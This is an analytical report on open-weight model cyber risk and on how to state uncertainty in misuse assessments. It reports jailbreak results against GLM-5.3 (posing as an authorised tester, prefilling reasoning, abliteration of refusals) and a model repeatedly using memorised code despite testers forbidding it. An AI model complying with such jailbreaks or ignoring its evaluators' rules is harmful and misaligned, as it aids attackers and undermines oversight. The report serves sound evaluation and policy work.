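Assessments can also overstate a model's capability. In October 2026 Irregular examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had inserted into open-source software. According to Pogorelec, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. The original software was in the model's training data, so the model could compare the altered version with the code it had memorised. This broke no rule in those runs. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited the model from writing out memorised code, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers.

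This doesn't mean that 80 per cent of the successes were false. In some runs the memory gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. But remembering the original program helps most when a tester has just changed it. If a flaw has been in a program for years, the remembered version contains it too, so the model can't find it by comparing the two. A high score on inserted flaws may therefore overstate the model's ability to find new ones in real software.

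The finding has less bearing on the three attack scenarios that GLM-5.3 completed, because those were different tests that required it to move through simulated networks. It may also not explain much of the improvement over GLM-5.2. The two models share a base model, so they have probably memorised much of the same code, although later training could have added more. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than any one model's score.

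Developers can also inflate scores by training towards well-known tests. Interconnects describes mild forms of this as standard across the industry and notes that Z.ai's share price responds to public rankings, but it considers the GLM-5.3 results genuine. Scores also depend on which answers are counted. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and counted the best. When they counted only the first or last, success rates fell on most tests. On the medical test, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Counting the best answer is fair for an attacker who can test each one, but it overstates how much a model helps someone who can't tell which answer is right.

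Irregular's finding also shows that the usual precautions are incomplete. Z.ai restricted web access during its cyber tests to stop the model from looking up solutions, but this doesn't stop a model from using solutions it has already memorized. Assessors can use private software or write new programs for each test, but both take more work than using public code, and new programs may be simpler than the systems attackers target.

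## How has the framework's 2024 verdict on automated vulnerability detection held up?

Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models for automated vulnerability detection as low and stated the assumptions behind that rating, so readers can check those assumptions against what has happened since.

### Why the risk looked low in 2024

The threat was that hackers, working alone, in small groups or for a state, would use open models to find flaws in other people's software. Attackers already had tools for this, such as *fuzzing* programs, which feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. They also had a built-in advantage, because they needed only one exploitable flaw while defenders had to deal with all of them. Defenders layered their protections, ran the same tools on their own code and paid outsiders to report bugs.

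Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had used an open model to automate vulnerability detection. They also didn't think closed models were much of an obstacle. A company can monitor its customers, but a request to find flaws in code may look the same whether the customer wants to fix them or exploit them. New defences looked promising. Researchers had used language models to extend a popular fuzzing tool to more code, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

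The rating was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best detection tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between offence and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

Evidence from 2026 is relevant to whether anyone should still rely on the 2024 rating, but it can't show that the rating was wrong about the models of early 2024. Much of this evidence is also about exploiting flaws, whereas the 2024 analysis covered only finding them.

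### How far open models trail closed ones

Defenders have better tools than attackers if the best models are closed and the developers let defenders use them first. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. The value of such a head start depends partly on how soon an open model matches the closed one.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag between open and closed models by finding closed models with similar results and comparing release dates. In July 2026 it put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. According to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the web-hosting company Donweb, CAISI thought the same model was about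 four months behind.

| Who made the estimate | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks testing single skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI gives the network result less weight because it tested fewer networks than short tasks. AISI's overall range also slightly overrates another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. On a simulated corporate network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest cyber models. But AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

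A lag in months does not measure the size of the gap in capability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that model with a closed one four months older, but also compared it with Mythos Preview, which was two months older. The test was ExploitBench, whose tasks involve 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent of the points and Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent. AISI warned that it could not predict from its own estimate whether open models would reproduce the jump Mythos Preview had made.

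CAISI reports a standard error of 0.9 points for GLM-5.2's score, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 19.6 to 23.2. Two weeks later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a score of 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, and Z.ai's own figure was 24.4. Both are outside the interval. The differences are small and may come from the test settings, which the standard error does not account for because it covers only chance variation within one set-up. CAISI also said that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but did not give a numerical probability.

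The joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was more tentative. The two institutes called it preliminary and gave Kimi K3's overall cyber ability a wider interval than other models' because the estimate came from a single benchmark. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and completed the simulated corporate attack in one of ten attempts. But it never ran code of its choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20. A model with no successes in 41 tries could still have a true success rate of about 7 per cent, so this result put Kimi K3 well behind the leaders but did not show that it was incapable.

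### Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported Anthropic's tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They concluded that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do.

Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, and Donweb both report that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12.2 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 per cent). With this many attempts, two equally good models could easily differ by four points by chance, so this result doesn't show that either is better. The true margin of error is probably larger, because the attempts cover only 41 flaws. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models of the time, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6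 Sol, on the same benchmark.

Anthropic also set 100 tasks based on other open-source software. GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 per cent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Vonk writes that Anthropic sees this as crossing a threshold. If each model had one attempt per task, that reading depends on four successes by GLM-5.3. A model with a true success rate of 2 per cent would fail all 100 tasks about 13 per cent of the time, so the older models may have been closer to the threshold than they appeared.

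Neither test provides much evidence about discovery, and ExploitBench gives the model the flaw's location. Another exercise came closer to the 2024 question. An Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maker. Kapoor and colleagues had no such example in 2024. However, this was a single exercise, run by a professional who may have known where to look.

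Anthropic's tests of safeguards also weaken one reason for the low rating, that closed models might not stop this kind of misuse either. In simulated requests, pretending to be an authorised security tester got GLM-5.3 to help 64 per cent of the time, and writing the beginning of its reasoning for it worked 92 per cent of the time. Neither method worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Abliteration*, an edit to the weights that suppresses refusals, worked on GLM-5.3 every time. Anthropic's first attempt at this edit cost about $4,400 in computing time, according to Donweb. But the simulation didn't run any code, so it measured how often the model agreed to help, not whether an attack would have succeeded.

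Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) describes substantial commercial interests in the wider dispute. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues for more open American models, which could also bring Nvidia more customers for its chips. In the blog post *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn acknowledges Anthropic's financial motive but thinks the company is right about this model.

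Other testers support Anthropic's main finding. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack tasks, and that the company had never recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model. The comparison with Claude's safeguards deserves more caution, because Anthropic was testing its own product.

Defenders therefore still have access to better models than anyone can download, but they are only months ahead. Mythos Preview gave them four to five months before a comparable open model appeared. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, but only for the two weeks before it published the weights.

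### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders have invested in finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic says participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai reports 2,436 flaws found with GLM-5.3 in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) describes the flaws as verified and adds that two universities and several Chinese security companies took part. Still, Z.ai's total comes from a company launching a product, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws an older tool would have found.

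Open models have also helped defenders. Z.ai launched a service called OpenVuln that scans code with GLM-5.3, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggests the model could make such scans cheaper. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. These examples fit the assumption made by Kapoor and colleagues, who explicitly counted open models among the tools defenders would use.

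Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. jyn considers this the hard part. Attackers need only one flaw that remains unpatched. Suppose an open model lets them find 70 flaws in a widely used program, and defenders found the same 70 some months earlier with a better model. Attackers are left with three or four flaws if users have installed 95 per cent of the fixes by the time the open model arrives, but with 28 if users have installed only 60 per cent.

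Known flaws have also become cheap to exploit. In one of Anthropic's tests, turning a publicly listed flaw into a working exploit cost $20.40, according to Donweb. An organisation that takes months to install updates is therefore more exposed than it was when such an exploit required a specialist's time. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The assumption that defenders would invest looks sound for large software companies but much weaker for organisations that only use the software, and the 2024 analysis didn't distinguish between them.

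### Lambert's reply and later evidence

Experts disagree about whether AI has shifted the balance towards attackers. ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now* is an interview with Joshua Saxe, a former head of AI security at Meta who has since co-founded a security company. It discusses why AI has so far favoured defenders, partly by helping them fix many bugs. But in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe warns that open models let attackers look for unknown flaws without anyone noticing. These views are compatible if the first describes what has happened so far and the second describes what may happen next.

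The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June 2026 that AI was making threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think they can keep such capabilities from malicious actors. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), published the same week, reported that many AI-written exploits seen in real use weren't very good and that attackers generally lacked the skill to use AI on a massive scale.

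Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, answered Anthropic's warning on 6 October in a post called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. According to Donweb's summary, Lambert accepted that GLM-5.3 had reached the level people associated with Mythos, but saw little public evidence that anything had changed more than a month after the weights came out. Lambert thought that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model, there would have been more incidents but the world would have been more or less fine. Lambert also pointed out that public information mostly links existing attacks to closed models.

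That last point is weaker than it seems. Anthropic's *threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026) describes suspected state-backed groups and criminals misusing its models, but nobody could compile such a report on private copies of GLM-5.3. Closed models would therefore dominate the public record even if attackers used open ones just as often. Still, the cases show that attackers can also use closed models, which reduces the marginal risk of an open one.

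The lack of known attacks can be turned into a rough upper limit. Suppose attackers use the model in *n* serious attacks a month on average, and investigators publicly trace a share *q* of them to the model within that month. If the attacks are independent, the probability of hearing about none is

e^(−nq)

If *n* attacks occur and each has a probability *q* of being publicly reported within the month, the probability of seeing no reports falls below 5 per cent when *nq* is greater than about 3. A month without reports is therefore good evidence against more than 3/*q* attacks. That limit would be 3 if investigators traced every attack, and 150 if they traced one in 50. The share traced is likely to be especially low in the first month, because attackers need time to prepare, victims need time to notice, and investigators need time to publish.

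People would notice very large attacks even if nobody knew which model was responsible, so a quiet September does count against the fear that publishing a model like Mythos would immediately cause widespread disruption. It is much weaker evidence about stealthy theft or flaws that attackers are saving for later. It also doesn't show why September was quiet. Attackers may have lacked the skill to use the model, or Glasswing may already have removed the flaws they would have exploited. Lambert admitted to having much to learn about how cybersecurity works in practice and expected the real answer to take years.

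On October 30, Lambert (2026) returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a run of critical flaws in widely used software that people were calling "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had also just stopped withdrawals because it suspected that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert considered the cryptocurrency industry a poor indicator because of its long history of thefts. Reports of overstretched security teams seemed to Lambert like "the system working", with more people and money going into repairs.

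The number of newly disclosed flaws was rising steeply, but this is ambiguous evidence. The count rises when defenders search harder, and it could also rise if attackers were succeeding more often and victims were discovering how the attackers got in. It also doesn't separate the effects of open models from those of closed ones, so it can't show whether GLM-5.3's release added to the harm.

### What the written assumptions were worth

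An assessor should no longer apply the 2024 rating to a model like GLM-5.3. Open models can now find unknown flaws in a major browser with little supervision, and closed models seem to have better protection against misuse than Kapoor and colleagues expected. This evidence doesn't show that the marginal risk is high, because nobody has measured how much harm attackers do with open models that they couldn't do without them.

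This reassessment is much easier because Kapoor and colleagues wrote down their assumptions. These show a later reader what to check, namely how long defenders keep their lead and how much they accomplish in that time, which a bare rating of "low" would not have done. But the assumptions about vulnerability detection leave out cost, even though the general description of the framework's last step mentions that cheaper computation could make misuse easier to scale up. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated corporate attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

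The assumptions are also too vague to be clearly proven wrong. Defenders have "better access" whether they are two years ahead or two weeks, and Kapoor and colleagues didn't specify how large a change in the balance would be dramatic. They gave no probabilities for the assumptions, so readers can't tell how surprised to be if one turns out to be false. They described the *current* marginal risk as low, but gave no date after which readers should stop relying on the rating and no event that should prompt a new one. If they had written that the rating assumed defenders were at least six months ahead, AISI's July estimate would have been a reason to review it about a month before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

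## What should a statement of uncertainty contain?

The assumptions behind the 2024 verdict on vulnerability detection were hard to check because they included no figures or dates. They still met the framework's sixth step, because Kapoor and colleagues prescribe no format or scale. An assessor could complete the step with one sentence saying that models may improve faster than expected.

The assumptions they suggest stating, such as how quickly attackers will adapt, are also all about the future. An assessor can be just as wrong about the present, for instance because a test was too small or measured the wrong thing.

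### Where the doubt comes from

Suppose a developer wants to publish Lark, a hypothetical open-weight model that copies voices, and runs a trial to estimate how much the model would help a scammer. The estimate could be wrong for several unrelated reasons.

| Source of doubt | How it could mislead the assessor about Lark | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation | A few of the people who took the calls happened to be unusually trusting. | A larger trial |
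| Measurement error | The callers were actors, who can imitate a relative without software. | Callers who resemble real offenders |
| The account of how harm happens | The assessor assumed that better voices mean bigger losses, but banks stop most of the transfers. | Evidence on each stage between the call and the loss |
| The list of threats | People use Lark for something nobody considered. | A wider search before release and monitoring afterwards |

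A published standard error or interval usually covers only chance variation, as CAISI's did for GLM-5.2. A larger trial narrows the interval but doesn't address the other three problems, so a large trial that measures the wrong thing gives a narrow interval around a wrong answer. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) says that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete understanding of how a system works, and suggests looking at how earlier estimates of the same quantity have changed over time.

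An assessor who gives a range should also say whether it covers doubt about the average or chance variation around it. Suppose scammers using Lark succeed ten times a month on average. Some months will have six successes and others 15, so even an expert who knows the average exactly can't predict next month's figure. If an expert doesn't know whether the average is five or 20, research could settle that. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a guide to estimating AI risk in numbers, experts' ranges cover only their doubt about the underlying value. A reader who takes such a range as a forecast for a particular month will find the actual figure outside it more often than expected.

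### Likelihood and confidence

*Likelihood* is how probable an event is, and *confidence* is how well supported the estimate of that probability is. Two assessors could each give a release a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious incident within a year. One has studied 50 similar releases, five of which led to incidents, and the other is guessing. One more release without an incident would hardly change the first assessor's estimate but could reasonably change the second's a lot. A reader who sees only "10 per cent" can't tell whether it is based on evidence or a guess.

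The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses a separate scale for each. To judge confidence, its authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five levels, from very low to very high. For likelihood they use fixed terms:

| Term | Probability |
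|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to treat confidence as a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80 per cent. They also forbid using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". An assessor who has no idea whether criminals will adopt a model, and answers 50 per cent to be modest, is still claiming that adoption is far more likely than, say, 5 per cent.

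IPCC reports usually give either a probability or a level of confidence, and they can leave confidence unstated if it is high. Assessors of AI misuse will seldom have evidence that good, so they should normally give both. They should also follow the IPCC's advice to judge causes and effects separately. An assessor might have high confidence that Lark will help a scammer who uses it, but low confidence that many scammers will use it.

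The likelihood terms are less useful for rare disasters. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15 per cent, rising to about 1 per cent if AI systems acquired certain abilities. That is nearly a sevenfold increase, but "exceptionally unlikely" describes both figures. The IPCC prefers a numerical range where the evidence allows one. It also encourages authors to describe improbable extremes, because they can matter a great deal if they are large or irreversible.

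### What "no significant uplift" leaves open

Suppose 100 volunteers in the Lark trial ring strangers who have agreed to take part in a simulation. Of the 50 callers without Lark, five succeed in passing as a relative. Of the 50 with it, eight succeed. The success rates are 10 and 16 per cent, a difference of 6 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is

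√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 50 + 0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 points

A 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −7 to +19 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true difference.

Because this interval includes zero, the researchers would report "no significant uplift". But it also includes an increase of 19 points, which would nearly triple the success rate, from 10 to 29 per cent. The ratio between the two rates is even less certain, because the rate without Lark is uncertain too. Callers with Lark succeeded 1.6 times as often, with an interval from about 0.6 to 4.6.

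If the true rates were exactly 10 and 16 per cent, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in seven, so "no significant uplift" was the most likely result before the trial began. To have an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference, the developer would need about 490 callers in each group.

It would be more useful to decide beforehand how much uplift would matter and then check whether the interval rules out that much. If the developer is worried about the success rate doubling, an increase of 10 points, this trial can't rule that out.

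### The 2026 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of this kind, run in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a set of biology tasks for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

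Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not significant, but the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or raised it to about 17 per cent. A rough calculation of the difference in percentage points gives an interval from −9 to +6, which looks more precise because success was so rare that even a large ratio adds few points. Both measures are worth reporting, because the difference indicates how many extra people would succeed and the ratio is easier to use in a longer calculation of risk.

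Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them when they planned the trial. The actual rates were much lower, and they calculated afterwards that this left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

The rest of the data suggests a modest benefit. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. On one of these, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without models, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. However, testing several tasks and counting participants in two ways makes it more likely that one result will look significant by chance.

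At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people also succeeded with AI models than without them. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability of some benefit. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the main results were uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, although it uses far more of the data.

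Hong and colleagues conclude that models from mid-2025 did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex procedures. That seems fair for a typical task, but for the full sequence the trial can't rule out an increase that many people would call substantial. These intervals also leave out measurement error. Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine, so more practised users might have got more help. Hong and colleagues advise against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

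The answer also depends on what researchers measure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), a study by Scale AI and its partners, found a fourfold gain in novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Even the bottom of that interval is slightly above the top of the interval in the laboratory trial. An assessor who reports "uplift" without naming the outcome could cite either result.

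### How doubts multiply

An uplift figure is only one part of an estimate of harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the calculation for each type of cyberattack is

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Each factor has its own range, and the ranges multiply. If an assessor expects 1,000 extra scam calls a year, of which 10 per cent succeed, with an average loss of $2,000, the estimated harm is $200,000 a year. Suppose the 90 per cent range for each of the three figures runs from a third of the figure to three times it. The harm is then about $7,400 if all three are at the bottom of their ranges and $5.4 million if all three are at the top.

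If the errors in the three figures are unrelated, they are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction, so the 90 per cent range for the result narrows to about $30,000 to $1.3 million. This assumes each figure is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor. But the errors may be linked. If Lark is easier to use than the assessor thinks, more people will try it, more of their calls will succeed, and they may get more money from each victim. If one mistake causes all three errors, the full range of $7,400 to $5.4 million applies.

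Linked errors also raise the average loss. Losses have no upper limit but can't fall below zero, so high outcomes raise the average more than low ones lower it. In this example, the middle estimate is $200,000 whether or not the errors are linked, but the average is about $390,000 if they are unrelated and about $1.5 million if one mistake causes them all.

Righetti's estimates widen in the same way. The top of the 90 per cent range is about 18 times the bottom for the number of people capable of an attack, 70 times for the annual chance of an epidemic, and about 240 times for expected deaths.

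Murray and colleagues combine ranges by *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. To preserve links between errors, they take all the values in each draw from the same expert, so that if an expert is pessimistic about several factors, those estimates stay together.

The chances of success at each step of an attack can be linked too. If an attack has three steps and an attacker has a 50 per cent chance at each, the overall chance is 12.5 per cent if the steps are independent. If one skill decides all three, the overall chance could be as high as 50 per cent. Murray and colleagues therefore ask for the chance of completing each step given that the attacker has completed the one before.

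Splitting an attack into more steps makes each one easier to judge and shows where a defence would do the most good. But according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, it makes assessors more likely to miss routes that a broader question would have covered. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they judge each step, so the combined figure doesn't describe any attack they had in mind.

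### Asking experts

Nobody has measured most of these factors, so assessors often ask experts to estimate them, a method called *expert elicitation*. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine considered a criminal group that attacks small businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

The researchers showed the experts a series of test problems of increasing difficulty. For each one, they asked what would happen if this were the hardest problem the criminals' AI could solve. Each answer had four parts: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure the expert was that the truth lay between the two limits. Letting experts choose their own level of certainty is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop,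 and then answered again in private. The researchers did not require a consensus and combined the final answers mathematically, with equal weight for every expert.

Private answers matter because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, as Mastrandrea and colleagues warn. But the process is slow. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to make up to 50 estimates, twice.

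The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI improved. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they perhaps should if they know their colleagues disagree. Individual scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, and averaged 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges. One expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Another gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for attackers without AI, apparently because they overlooked that value.

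*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot that excluded two experts because they had misread the question. The remaining answers suggested that the AI of the time raised a criminal group's chance of creating working malware from 25 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent, an estimate that nobody can check directly.

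For their other eight types of attack, Murray and colleagues replaced the human experts with a language model playing five invented specialists. In the ransomware case, where they used both, the simulated experts agreed with one another more than the people did, perhaps only because the five characters were too similar. The simulated experts' estimates of some quantities were also up to 70 per cent lower. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and they acknowledge that their method can't handle unknown unknowns and may handle rare catastrophes badly.

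Experts' forecasts can sometimes be compared with what happened. Before Hong and colleagues had results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

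| Who made the forecast | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but had the largest errors, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. However, there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

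The same forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold spread. After the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's predictions, the median fell to 0.2 per cent and the spread narrowed considerably. Parry and colleagues describe this as greater consensus. The forecasters may have learned something from the trial, but they may also have moved towards one another's answers, which would not make the estimate more accurate.

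Experts have also underestimated how well models would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports an earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert thought that the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent once AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Forecasters later overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory, so an assessor can't correct for both errors by moving every estimate in the same direction.

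### False precision and vague words

These errors give critics a good reason to distrust numbers. A figure such as 0.15 per cent looks like a measurement even if it comes from a chain of guesses, and people may repeat it without its range. Righetti notes that experts have long disputed whether numerical methods are suitable for assessing terrorism, since attacks are rare, and that two analysts of nuclear terrorism used similar models but reached very different conclusions.

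However, replacing the numbers with words would hide how much forecasters disagree. On the IPCC's scale, forecasters who answered 0.005 per cent and 1 per cent would both say "exceptionally unlikely". They could then argue about whether to publish a model without discovering that one of them thinks the danger is 200 times greater. Murray and colleagues publish detailed figures so that critics can point to the exact step at which they disagree. For example, two people may accept the same number of attackers and the same damage per attack but differ about the chance of success, and they would then know to study that next.

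Assessors should therefore round numbers to match the evidence, print the range beside every estimate and explain where each figure came from. Where they have no basis for a figure, they can describe the evidence and the level of agreement instead, as the IPCC does. Readers need the range because estimates with similar medians can differ greatly on the worst case. Righetti also asked six subject specialists and five superforecasters for their own figures. Their median for the annual chance of an epidemic was 0.1 per cent, close to Righetti's 0.15 per cent, but their range for expected deaths was wider, at 100 to 68,000 a year compared with Righetti's 146 to 35,000.

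### A model statement for Lark

A statement for Lark could look like this. All the figures are invented, but the yearly total is based on the roughly $5 million that Americans reported losing to distress scams in 2025.

| Part | What the assessor writes |
|---|---|
| Scope | Money that lone fraudsters with a laptop take from people in the United States by imitating relatives, in the 12 months after release. The baseline is the voice models and services already available. |
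| Estimate | Lark adds about $2 million in losses. |
| Range | The 90 per cent range runs from a fall of $1 million to a rise of $16 million. There is about a one in five chance that Lark adds nothing or reduces losses. |
| Confidence | Low. The evidence is limited to one trial with 100 callers. Agreement is medium among five assessors who wrote down their estimates separately. |
| Key assumptions | True losses are about $20 million a year, four times the reported figure (range $10 million to $40 million). One in six callers switches to Lark (range one in 18 to one in two). Banks keep delaying unusual transfers (90 per cent likely). Nobody publishes a markedly better version of Lark within the year (70 per cent likely). |
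| Unlisted threats | A further $500,000, with very low confidence. In a review of earlier voice models, harms that nobody had listed made up a fifth of known losses. |
| Review triggers | Reported losses from these scams exceed $7 million in any 12 months. Someone publishes a version that succeeds twice as often in the same trial. A large bank stops delaying transfers. Anyone documents a type of harm that is not on the list. |
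| Expiry | Nobody should rely on this statement more than 12 months after release. |

The estimate is $20 million multiplied by the one-sixth of callers who switch and by the 60 per cent improvement in the trial. Most of the doubt is about the trial result and the number of callers who would switch, so a bigger trial would improve the estimate more than better crime statistics would. To calculate the range, the assessor treated the errors as unrelated and assumed that both predictions in the list of assumptions come true. If Lark is easier to use than expected, or someone improves it, losses could exceed $16 million more often than the statement implies, and the assessor should say so next to the range.

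The allowance for unlisted threats has its own line so that readers can challenge it. The fault-tree experiment showed that people usually underestimate what is missing from a list, so the assessor based the allowance on earlier models. It is probably still too low, because the review could count only harms that somebody had noticed.

The triggers refer to things that people outside the company can observe. "A confirmed case involving Lark" would be a poor trigger, because victims and police can rarely tell which model an offender used. Total reported losses are easier to follow, but they can rise for reasons unrelated to Lark. Losses above $7 million should therefore lead to a new assessment, without assuming that Lark caused the increase. Someone also has to watch for each trigger, so the developer could name a person to make monthly checks of the crime figures and the sites that host altered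 copies, and say where that person will publish the results.

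## How should uncertainty affect the decision to release weights?

Two models with the same estimated risk can call for different decisions. Suppose two developers each estimate a 5 per cent chance that their model would cause a disaster. The first bases its estimate on a long record, in which about one in 20 similar models led to a disaster for reasons that no test revealed beforehand. The second guesses that there is a one-in-20 chance its model can help with a dangerous task, but hasn't yet run an experiment that would show whether the model can.

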